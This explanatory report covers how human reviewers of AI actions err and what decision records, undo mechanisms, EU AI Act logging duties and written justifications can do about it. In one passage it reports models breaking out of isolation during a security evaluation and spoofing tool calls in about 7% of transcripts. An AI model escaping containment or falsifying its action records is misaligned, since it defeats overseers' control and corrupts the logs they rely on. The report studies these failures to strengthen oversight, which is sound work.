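# Recording and Reversing Human Decisions in AI Oversight

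## Human review decisions in AI oversight and what can go wrong with them

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the Act expects these people to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and be able to override or reverse it. This work consists of many individual decisions, such as a programmer letting a coding agent run a command, an analyst closing an alert, or a doctor changing a machine's reading of a scan. Each of these is a *review decision*, a person's decision about something an AI system did, proposes to do or has flagged, and the person who makes it is the *reviewer*.

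Reviewers make mistakes too, so an organisation that relies on them needs a way to find out later what a reviewer decided and why, to reopen the decision, and to repair the damage if the decision was wrong.

### From proposal to effect

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop with four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide, and intervene. In its hospital example, a radiologist notices that an AI tool has misread a scan, judges that the error endangers the patient, decides to override the tool, and changes the report. The change alters the situation, and the radiologist returns to monitoring.

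With a software agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, most of that loop shrinks to one prompt on a screen. For example, a company's agent is tidying its customer database. It finds 1,200 customers who have not logged in for two years and asks for permission to delete their records as dormant. The reviewer sees the command and the count, and approves after 40 seconds. The agent deletes the records, but some were still in use, belonging to customers who never log in because their orders arrive through another system.

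The reviewer spent forty seconds on 1,200 records, or thirty records a second, so they cannot have looked at the records themselves and must have judged the agent's description of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on agents and file systems, counts user review as a contributing cause in 105 of 290 problem reports. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

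### Four kinds of review decision

The customer-records case is an approval in advance. The reviewer decides before anything has happened, so a refusal usually causes only a delay. Developers who use coding agents make decisions like this all day.

In alert triage, a monitor, which may itself be an AI system, flags something suspicious, and the reviewer decides whether to dismiss the alert, investigate or escalate. The main difficulty is volume. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for intruders, received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or about two to thirteen a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 49% had correctly matched activity that turned out to have an ordinary business explanation. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time but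 miss every attack. The same arithmetic applies to any monitor that looks for rare events, including one that watches AI agents.

In the third kind, the system recommends and the reviewer may override. Poland's public employment service worked this way between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could formally change the category. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reports that this power had little effect in practice. Advisers had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

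Finally, a reviewer may sanction a user by warning them or by suspending or closing their account. The AI company Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*, and banned users can appeal. The total does not separate bans that a person decided from automatic ones.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful rejection

A reviewer makes a *wrongful approval* by letting through an AI action or output they should have stopped, and a *wrongful rejection* by stopping one they should have let through. Both errors can happen in all four kinds of decision.

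| Review decision | Wrongful approval | Wrongful rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action in advance | The agent deletes records that are in use | The reviewer blocks a harmless clean-up |
| Triaging an alert | The analyst dismisses an alert about a harmful action | The analyst halts an agent that was doing its job |
| Overriding a recommendation | The doctor accepts a wrong reading | The doctor overrules a correct one |
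| Sanctioning a user | Someone who misuses the system keeps access | An innocent user loses access |

The two errors rarely do equal harm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) makes this point about security teams, where a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation cause very different losses. A sensible reviewer will lean towards the less harmful error.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people pick out signals from noise, separates that lean from the reviewer's actual ability to tell good from bad. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to overseers that are themselves language models, but the definitions carry over to people. Let H be the share of flawed items that the overseer rejects and F the share of sound items that the overseer rejects anyway. With z as the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the two quantities are

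d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The sensitivity, d′, measures how different flawed and sound work look to the overseer. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a problem the overseer wants before rejecting work, and a negative value means the overseer rejects readily. If a manager tells reviewers to be stricter, c falls, and reviewers wrongly approve work less often but wrongly reject it more often. Reducing both kinds of error requires a higher d′, which means better information, more time or more skill.

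### Reversal and undo

Suppose the company discovers the mistake and the reviewer withdraws the approval. This is a *reversal*, in which one review decision replaces another. The customers' records are still gone. Getting them back requires an *undo*, which means removing or offsetting the decision's effects in the world. In this case, someone has to restore the records from a backup. Even a perfect restoration may leave some effects in place, such as an order that failed while the record was missing.

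The company might also undo part of the action without fully reversing the approval, by restoring only the records that are in use and letting the approval stand for the rest. If the reviewer has second thoughts before the agent runs the command, reversing the approval is enough, because there is nothing to undo yet.

Fortune (2026) reported that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website when he realised that the live site was being destroyed, including a database that held years of course data. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what it could safely delete, so it erased the production system instead of cleaning up duplicates. By then, changing his mind could not reverse the deletion, and the data had to be recovered. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev's account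 of the incident, explains how the database was restored.

### Why reviewers accept what they see

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It affects experts as well as novices. The European Union's paper cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience.

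Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. This is weak evidence by itself because, as the company acknowledges, most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment, in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing harmful. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

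That last figure is hardly better than the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users reject. Using 3% as a stand-in for F and 13.6% for H gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 1.5. The two rates come from different groups of people, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that reviewers have some ability to spot danger and a very strong tendency to approve.

There are reasons to discount the experiment somewhat. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code or customers of their own to lose. Engineers guarding their own database might check more carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 76.6% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was replacing most of these prompts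 with a classifier, an automated check on each action, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

People's reports of their own care may be unreliable, though, and other self-reports are less flattering. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers on safety-critical systems approved actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven action types in the survey.

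Automation bias probably does not explain all of this. The testers' decline over a session looks more like fatigue than growing trust in the machine, and a third of the practitioners that Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful about requests over time. The same Claude Code users who approve nearly every command reject 39% of the agent's plans. This may be because plans are written in ordinary language and come up less often than commands.

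Coding agents are also changing which decisions reach a person. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the classifier by default, returning to manual approval when it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Deleting 1,200 customer records is such a change. If software handles routine approvals, people will have fewer decisions to make, but those decisions will matter more.

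### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

The European Union's paper puts more of the blame on the organisations that set up the review than on the reviewer who had 40 seconds. It lists twelve mistaken assumptions behind human oversight, and several of them apply to the customer-records case.

One mistaken assumption is that a decision stops being automated once a person signs it off. If the reviewer approves mainly because the agent proposed the action, the paper argues, the process is in effect automatic. Another is that reviewers have real authority, but they may avoid overriding the system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Organisations also tend to assume that reviewers know what to do, and so give them no protocol for when to intervene. Someone has to decide before the prompt appears whether the reviewer should, for example, open ten of the 1,200 records at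 random or ask the sales team.

Less obviously, an agent's explanations can lead reviewers to worse decisions. The paper cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. They chose significantly worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easily readable explanation. "No login for two years" is that type of explanation, because it is short, clear and true but leaves out the customers who order by another route.

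Reviewers' incentives can also undermine review. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to find and recover overpaid welfare. Staff were formally responsible for checking its debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

The paper takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a means to override the system, the relevant information, the agency to use the override, and intentions that fit the job. The reviewer in the example had a reject button but lacked the relevant information, which was enough to make the oversight ineffective. The paper's evidence is mostly a collection of cases, so it shows that these failures happen in serious institutions but gives little indication of how often.

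### The dispute over reversibility

Since reviewers are this fallible, making their decisions reversible seems like an obvious remedy. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant their agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Salerno and colleagues propose that permission prompts show whether the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings when they can't.

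Supporters of reversible decisions can argue that errors get corrected and that reviewers have a reason to look carefully the first time if they know someone may reopen the case. Reversibility might also make reviewers more willing to override the AI, because they can take back a mistaken override.

Safeguards that limit the damage from mistakes may make people review less carefully. Some of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed pay less attention when the agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage it can do. This can be reasonable. Suppose that an action is harmful with probability p, that a careful check catches the harm with probability q, that the harm would cause a loss L, and that the check takes effort valued at k. The check is worthwhile only if pqL > k. A good backup lowers L, so a sensible reviewer checks less. This becomes a problem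 when the reviewer overestimates how well the backup works, or when the remaining loss falls on customers who had no say in the matter.

Scrutiny can also backfire by encouraging *defensive decisions*, which protect the reviewer but can make the review worse. A reviewer who expects to answer for a decision may choose the one that is easiest to defend. That could mean following the machine's recommendation so that the machine gets the blame, or refusing everything doubtful because a refused deletion seldom causes trouble for anyone. The argument for reversibility therefore depends on how much of L an undo removes, and on whether people become more careful, less careful or just more self-protective when they know that someone can overrule them.

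## What to record about each decision

Suppose a customer calls three months after the agent's clean-up because her regular order has failed. The company needs to learn who approved the deletion of her record, what that person saw when approving it, and which other customers have the same problem. The *decision record*, the stored account of one review decision, should let someone who wasn't there work this out. An *audit trail* combines decision records with system events, such as the commands the agent ran, so that an investigator can reconstruct the whole case in order.

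*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple test of whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including the inputs, the output and any human intervention. The paper surveyed research on AI agents that trade securities and found no study that recorded everything the test requires. Because the survey covered research systems, the finding may not hold for the logs that trading firms keep. But finance has unusually strict record-keeping rules, so other fields are unlikely to do much better.

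### The fields

A record needs one identifier for the case and another for the action. The clean-up might involve dozens of commands and several approvals, and an investigator couldn't tell from the case number alone which approval covered the deletion. Agents also revise their proposals. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording work shared by people and AI agents, gives every stored item a unique ID. It allows two more, one that stays the same through all revisions and one that depends on the exact content. An investigator can then check whether the agent's deletions followed the list the reviewer approved or a later version.

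The record should include the action exactly as the agent would run it, with its arguments. "Delete dormant customers" is too vague, and in this case even the full command may be. If the command selects everyone whose last login is more than two years old and runs a day after the approval, it will include a few more customers whose deletion nobody approved. The record should therefore hold the list of 1,200 customer numbers. A *hash* of the list, a short code that changes if the list changes, is enough to detect a mismatch but can't be used to work out which customers to restore.

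The model version and the policy version matter for different reasons. If a faulty model version caused the agent's mistake, the company will want to find every other decision that involved that version. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal for signed records of what coding agents did, has separate fields for the model someone requested and the model that actually ran. This matters because, as Ren and colleagues note, vendors update the models they host, so a firm may be running something other than what it tested. Recording the policy version protects the reviewer. If the company tightens its deletion rules after the incident, an investigator should still judge the approval by the rules in force when it was given.

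The record should also include what the reviewer saw, which is often much less than what the company knew. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs typically focus on system events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, and so miss failures in how people delegate work and exercise oversight. Recording what was on the reviewer's screen fills part of that gap. The record should include anything that was available behind a link and whether the reviewer opened it, because otherwise an investigator will struggle to tell a careless reviewer from a badly designed prompt.

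The AI's recommendation needs a separate field from the reviewer's decision. If the log holds only the outcome, nobody can later calculate how often reviewers agree with the AI, or how often they agree when it is wrong.

The record should include a decision's scope and any conditions or time limit, as well as the yes or no. The reviewer may have approved only these 1,200 deletions or all future deletions of dormant customers, perhaps on condition that a backup exists, and perhaps only for today. If a reviewer chooses "don't ask again", that decision covers many later actions, and the record of each should point back to it. CHAP lets an agent ask a quick question with a default answer that takes effect if nobody replies in time. The record shouldn't show that default as a person's approval. CHAP also distinguishes someone who declines to decide from someone who never answered.

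The log needs to name the reviewer and state the authority under which they acted. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies point to an organisational chart when they should be able to produce the named reviewer, their decision authority and the escalation route. Software often fails to record these details. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed a logging system to trace its AI's behaviour and found that the log identified the organisation using the product but not the individual overseer. Kainan and Hershman's format is better, with a mandatory field for the accountable owner and an optional one for reviewers. In their worked example, though, the same person appears in both fields, and the reviewer field contains a login but no time or decision.

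The record should show when the reviewer opened the request and when they decided, so that readers can see how long the decision took. It should also show when the request first appeared, because time spent waiting in a queue may explain a hurried decision.

The last thing to record is whether anyone could still have stopped the action when the reviewer made the decision. The agent in the example was waiting for approval, so a refusal would have prevented the harm. An analyst who dismisses an alert about files that have already left the company also makes a mistake, but that mistake didn't cause the theft. With this field, an investigator can see how much harm the reviewer could have prevented, and the company can see whether there are already effects to undo.

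### The customer-records decision, filled in

Here is a full record for the running example, with invented details. The last column shows where each entry comes from.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Case and action | Case 2291, "tidy customer database"; action 17, first version | System |
| Exact action | Delete customers with no login since 14 September 2024; list of 1,200 customer numbers attached | System |
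| Model and policy | Model version 4.1 requested and used; deletion policy version 3 | System |
| What the reviewer saw | The command, the count and the agent's description; link to the list, not opened | System |
| AI's recommendation | Delete, because the customers are "dormant, no login for two years" | AI |
| Decision | Approved | System |
| Scope, conditions, expiry | These 1,200 records, once; no conditions; expires at midnight | System |
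| Reason | "Old accounts, fits the policy" | Reviewer |
| Identity and authority | Reviewer R-07, data administrator, may approve up to 5,000 deletions | System |
| Times on 14 September 2026 | Requested 10:14:05, opened 10:21:10, decided 10:21:50 | System |
| Could anyone still stop it? | Yes, the agent was waiting; deletion began at 10:21:52 | System |

The investigator can now see that the reviewer never opened the list, but the policy may be the bigger problem. If version 3 defines a dormant customer by logins alone, even a reviewer who checked every login date on the list would have approved the deletion. The company should fix the definition before it retrains the reviewer. It can also compare the 1,200 customer numbers with the other system's orders and restore the right records before more customers call.

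### How far to trust each entry

Ren and colleagues rank evidence about an AI agent roughly as an auditor would. They rank the agent's own reasoning and stated confidence lowest, in the same class as what managers tell an auditor about their company's accounts. Internal logs rank higher, and outside confirmation, such as a broker's statement, ranks highest.

Researchers have tended to collect the weakest kind of evidence. Of the ten types in the survey, studies of trading agents recorded the agent's reasoning and confidence most often, and human interventions eighth most often.

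Entries in a decision record deserve the most trust when the system measures them and the agent can't write them. Kainan and Hershman recount an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI models broke out of their isolation during a security evaluation. An independent review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. For a deletion, the entry for the exact action should therefore come from the database that carried it out, since the agent's account of its command could be false.

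Measured entries can still mislead. The 40 seconds are how long the prompt stayed open, and the reviewer may have spent them answering the phone, or may have already studied the case for an hour in another program. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't defend against a person who approves without reading. Cryptographic signatures don't help either, because they show who produced a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true.

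Some facts can come only from the reviewer, such as whether they called the sales team before approving. These facts are worth recording, but people misremember and slant their accounts to protect themselves, and asking them for reasons may change how they decide.

The AI's statements about itself deserve the least trust, but software can check parts of them. A program can check "no login for two years" against the login table, but "dormant" is an interpretation, and testing it means looking for activity elsewhere, such as in the order system. A good record would show which parts of the AI's explanation the system had confirmed. In this case, it would have shown a confirmed login date and an unconfirmed conclusion, which might have made the reviewer hesitate.

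### Rewording a draft or replacing its decision

Reviewers often edit the agent's draft and send the edited version rather than approving or rejecting the original. In CHAP this is an *override*, and the protocol stores it as an *override artefact*, a structured record of the change.

In the protocol's example, an agent drafts a reply to a customer with a damaged order. The reviewer, Alice, replaces one paragraph with a warmer one and adds a sentence saying she has requested a goodwill credit. The artefact identifies the original draft by its hash, lists each edit and the paragraph it applies to, and keeps the final text. It also holds Alice's name, the time, the relevant policies, searchable tags and her reason, which is that the tone was too procedural for a customer of eight years.

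The optional field *intent_preserved* is true if the reviewer kept the agent's decision and expressed it better, and false if the reviewer substituted a different decision. Without it, the log would not distinguish these two kinds of edit. Shahid and colleagues argue that the two kinds need different fixes. If reviewers keep rewording an agent's letters, the agent probably needs a better template. If they keep replacing its decisions, it may lack information or be working from an ambiguous policy. A company that counts every edit as a disagreement will overestimate how often its agent is wrong.

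The line between the two is not always clear. In the example, Alice's override has the value "true", but requesting a credit seems to go beyond rewording. An auditor who searched only for replaced decisions would miss this override, though a search for the tag about the credit would find it. The protocol doesn't check the value, so the value is no more reliable than the person or program that sets it.

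A company could remove some of the guesswork by deciding in advance which details count as part of the decision. For the customer records, any change to the list of customer numbers would count as a replacement, but a change to the wording of a farewell email would not. Software could then set the value by comparing the two versions, instead of relying on a person to report it.

CHAP is still a draft, published in June 2026 by people at Brightbeam AI. It has two working implementations but lists trials across different sectors among its future work. There is little evidence yet on whether busy reviewers would fill in these fields well.

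### What the rules require

Four articles of the European Union's AI Act bear on these records. All four concern high-risk systems.

| Article | Main duty | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime | Provider, the developer of the system |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it, including by disregarding, overriding or reversing its output | Provider |
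| 19 | Keep the automatic logs for at least six months | Provider |
| 26 | Assign oversight to competent people with authority, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months | Deployer, the organisation that uses the system |

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act that year because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include some in employment, education and law enforcement. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers.

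The amendment did not change the wording of the four articles, but it affects who has to follow them. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Commission may also limit how Articles 12, 14 and 19 apply to AI in products where product-safety law already gives equal protection. Many agents will never count as high-risk. A program that tidies a customer database probably won't, so the Act may not require the company in the example to keep a log.

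Even where the Act applies, it gives no specific guidance on what data to record, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for records of events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

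Some readers of the Act think it requires more than that. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system for finding gaps in companies' compliance, treats a timestamp, an operator ID and several other fields as mandatory, although Article 12 has no such list for most systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the operator of a high-risk agent is legally required to be able to reconstruct who authorised what. This may follow from Article 12's general demand for traceability, but the article doesn't state it explicitly. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more cautiously that a log can satisfy the letter of Article 12 and still be useless as evidence that anyone could exercise the oversight described in Article 14. That seems right, because a complete list of the agent's commands would show that the deletion happened but not whether any human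 had a fair chance to stop it.

Technical standards may eventually supply the missing detail. The main one, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), was open for voting until February 2026, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* page lists it as a final draft. A separate European draft, EN 18229-1, refers to ISO/IEC 24970. The German engineering association VDE says the European draft is meant to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a company that followed it could presume that it met the corresponding legal requirements. VDE's outline covers events for deployers to monitor and special provisions for remote biometric identification, but has no separate heading for reviewers' decisions.

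The United Kingdom's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is more direct. In its *Human review* guidance, it tells organisations to log when a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. In a separate passage on errors that reviewers might introduce, it asks for a log of human review decisions more generally, including the considerations behind the final decision. There it also recommends a process for looking at decisions again and suggests testing reviewers with deliberately misleading information. The ICO presents the logs as ways to meet its expectations and lets organisations choose the format.

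### Why approvals belong in the log

A log of overrides alone would leave out the approval in the customer-records case and every other wrongful approval in which the reviewer accepted what the AI proposed. An organisation could read the first piece of ICO advice as requiring only such a log.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 permission prompts are for dangerous commands, and reviewers refuse 13.6% of the dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and 3% of the harmless ones. They will stop about three dangerous commands and 29 harmless ones. A log of overrides will contain those 32 refusals but none of the 17 dangerous commands the reviewers approved, so someone who read it would conclude that the reviewers were too strict.

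An override log also doesn't show how many decisions were reviewed. Thirty-two refusals could come from 100 decisions or from 10,000, and a reviewer who approves everything doesn't appear in the log. The ICO's broader advice to log review decisions would fix this if organisations take it to include agreement, though its examples are of reviewers challenging or overriding the system. The AI Act has a similar weakness. A provider may treat a human approval as one of the events to log under Article 12, but the article doesn't mention the people who check the output except in remote biometric identification.

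Nearly all the fields in the table above come from the system, so recording an approval need not take any of the reviewer's time. The company can require written reasons only for overrides and high-stakes actions. This responds to the reasonable objection that routine approvals are mostly uninformative, and that asking people to document each one would make review slower and more mechanical.

### Storage, retention and privacy

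Text takes little space to store. If each record takes five kilobytes, the security centre that receives up to 134,000 alerts a day would produce at most 245 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. Adding a 200-kilobyte screenshot to each record would raise the total to about ten terabytes. Saving the text of the prompt and the version of the interface takes less space, and the screen can be redrawn from them if anyone asks to see it.

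Not every action needs the full record. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that run networks and computer systems, and argues that evidence and audit requirements should grow with the agent's authority. Looking up a customer's address needs perhaps a line in the log, while deleting 1,200 customer records needs everything in the table.

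Designers can save more space by storing a pointer to the evidence and a hash of it, as both CHAP and Kainan and Hershman's format allow. This is risky for deletions, because if the record only points to the customers' entries in the database, the agent destroys the evidence when it deletes them. Before the deletion runs, someone has to copy whatever an investigator would need.

How long to keep the records depends on how long mistakes take to surface. The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that the period must be appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months. A customer who orders once a year might discover the deletion after eleven months, and a company that kept its log for only six would have nothing to show her. A sensible period would cover the time errors usually take to surface, the time people have to complain, and the time the company needs to investigate.

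Keeping records longer is worse for privacy. The 1,200 customers include people who really did leave, and keeping their names and addresses in a log for years defeats much of the purpose of deleting them. Shahid and colleagues recommend that permanent log entries contain references to encrypted storage, with its own access rules and deletion dates, instead of the personal data itself. They say they have not yet worked out how a log that only grows should handle the European right to have personal data erased. One workable compromise is to keep customer numbers in the decision record, put the copied details in a separate encrypted store, and destroy that store once the complaints period ends.

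The reviewers have privacy interests too. A log with names, opening times and decisions also records in detail how fast each employee works and how often they disagree with the machine. *Engaged AI Governance* notes that recording individual overseers could conflict with data privacy. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk AI system on them at work, but it doesn't require similar notice about logging the people who oversee the system. That is left to general privacy and employment law.

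Surveillance can also make the data less reliable. If managers rank reviewers by speed, people will approve faster, much as Robodebt's staff did under their targets. If managers instead punish short reviews, people can leave the prompt open while they do something else, and the recorded time will rise from 40 seconds to two minutes without any more reading. The company can reduce both problems by logging a code such as R-07 instead of a name, keeping the list that links codes to names elsewhere, and letting investigators consult it only when they reopen a case. The codes won't hide identities in a team of three, because everyone will know whose they are.

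## Asking reviewers for written reasons

In the completed record of the customer deletion, the reviewer wrote only one entry, "Old accounts, fits the policy". A reason like that can help an investigator work out what the reviewer was thinking. Organisations often also hope that people will decide better if they have to justify their decisions. The most careful tests of this idea come from medicine, where researchers made doctors justify their antibiotic prescriptions.

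### The antibiotic trials

Viruses cause the vast majority of acute respiratory infections, such as colds and bronchitis. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, but doctors still widely prescribe them for these infections. In *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013) designed a prompt called an *accountable justification*. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections, the software showed a short summary of the guideline and a box for a reason in the clinician's own words. The reason went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the clinician left the box empty, the software entered "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A clinician who cancelled the order didn't have to write anything.

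*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) reports a pilot at one Chicago clinic, where 14 of 28 clinicians received the prompt for a year. In visits that didn't call for antibiotics, their prescribing rate fell from 22.2% to 4.7%, but the rate among the other 14 also fell, from 29.4% to 5.9%. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.98, where 1 means no effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the prompt could have more than halved the odds of an unneeded prescription or more than doubled them.

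The researchers suspected that everyone had improved because they knew they were in a study, or because colleagues in the same clinic talked to each other. There was also little left to improve, since the 28 clinicians together wrote only 46 unneeded prescriptions in 889 visits that year.

*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) dealt with the second problem by assigning whole practices, instead of individual clinicians, to receive the prompt or not. The trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and ran for 18 months. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in practices with the prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% in control practices, which received only education about the guidelines. The fall was 7.0 percentage points larger with the prompt, a statistically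 significant benefit, though control practices achieved most of the same improvement without it.

The benefit didn't last once the researchers switched the prompt off. *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the following year. The rate in the justification practices rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while the rate in the control practices fell from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. Among clinicians who had instead received regular emails comparing them with the lowest prescribers, the rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and stayed significantly below the controls'. The prompt seems to have worked as an obstacle while it was there, without teaching a lasting habit.

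That fits how its designers expected the prompt to work. According to the protocol by Persell and colleagues, the prompt shows clinicians what experts recommend and exposes their choice to colleagues. It also makes following the guideline easier, since clinicians only have to type something if they depart from it. The trials can't separate these effects, so some clinicians may have thought harder and others may just have avoided typing a reason. This hardly matters with antibiotics, because the designers knew in advance which option was usually wrong, but a company reviewing an AI's proposals often doesn't know that.

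People can also avoid a prompt. A clinician could have bypassed the box by entering a different diagnosis for which antibiotics are acceptable. The pilot's researchers looked for this and found no sign of it. A company that requires reasons for deletions of more than 1,000 records should make the same check, because someone could split a deletion of 1,200 records into two smaller ones.

Few studies have tried to repeat the result. Wang and Groene (2020) reviewed 17 studies in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, and only the pilot and the larger trial had tested accountable justifications. A related trial in their review required doctors to choose whether to prescribe a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for each eligible patient, and to give a justification. Prescribing rose by 4.1 percentage points compared with usual care,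 but the confidence interval included zero. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* (2026) finds that measures involving accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than other approaches. This is encouraging, but because the finding covers a mixed group of measures, it is weak evidence about written reasons alone.

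### What doctors write when they override an alert

Prescribing software also warns doctors when a drug may be dangerous, for example because it interacts with another drug. Doctors can usually override the warning, often by choosing a reason from a menu. Responding to these warnings is more like everyday AI review than the antibiotic trials are, because the warnings are frequent and doctors dismiss most of them.

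*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. Their most common reason, given for 33% of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. They gave no reason for 13% of overrides and wrote one in their own words for 0.6%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found similar stock answers elsewhere, including "will monitor" and "patients tolerated before".

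The worst data come from *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3%, the reason was "physician approved override", which only restates the decision, so about four in five overrides had no recorded clinical reason. Staff typed their own text for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh".

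People can also give a respectable reason for a bad decision. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care, assessors judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate, many because the combination of drugs risked a sharp fall in blood pressure or another serious reaction. Doctors had given "will monitor as recommended" as their reason for 44% of the 496. They chose "other" 98 times but explained it only 18 times. In six of those explanations, they said that another clinician had recommended the drug.

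This doesn't prove that the doctors were lying or careless. Most of the 496 overrides were not judged inappropriate, and the doctors who wrote "will monitor" may have meant it. But "will monitor" is a promise, and a hospital could check later test orders to see whether they kept it. Similarly, a reviewer who writes "backup exists, will check tomorrow" gives the company something to follow up, though the reason is of little use unless someone does.

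Three differences could plausibly explain why written reasons helped with antibiotics but turned into boilerplate here, though no trial in either group of studies isolated them. The antibiotic prompt appeared less often, since the infections studied in the pilot made up less than 8% of visits. It offered no ready-made answers, and clinicians knew that colleagues might read what they wrote.

### When having to answer for a decision helps

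Psychologists have studied accountability for decades, mostly in laboratory experiments where participants expect to explain their judgements to someone. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed this work and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be reasonably well informed, be interested in how people reached their judgements, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

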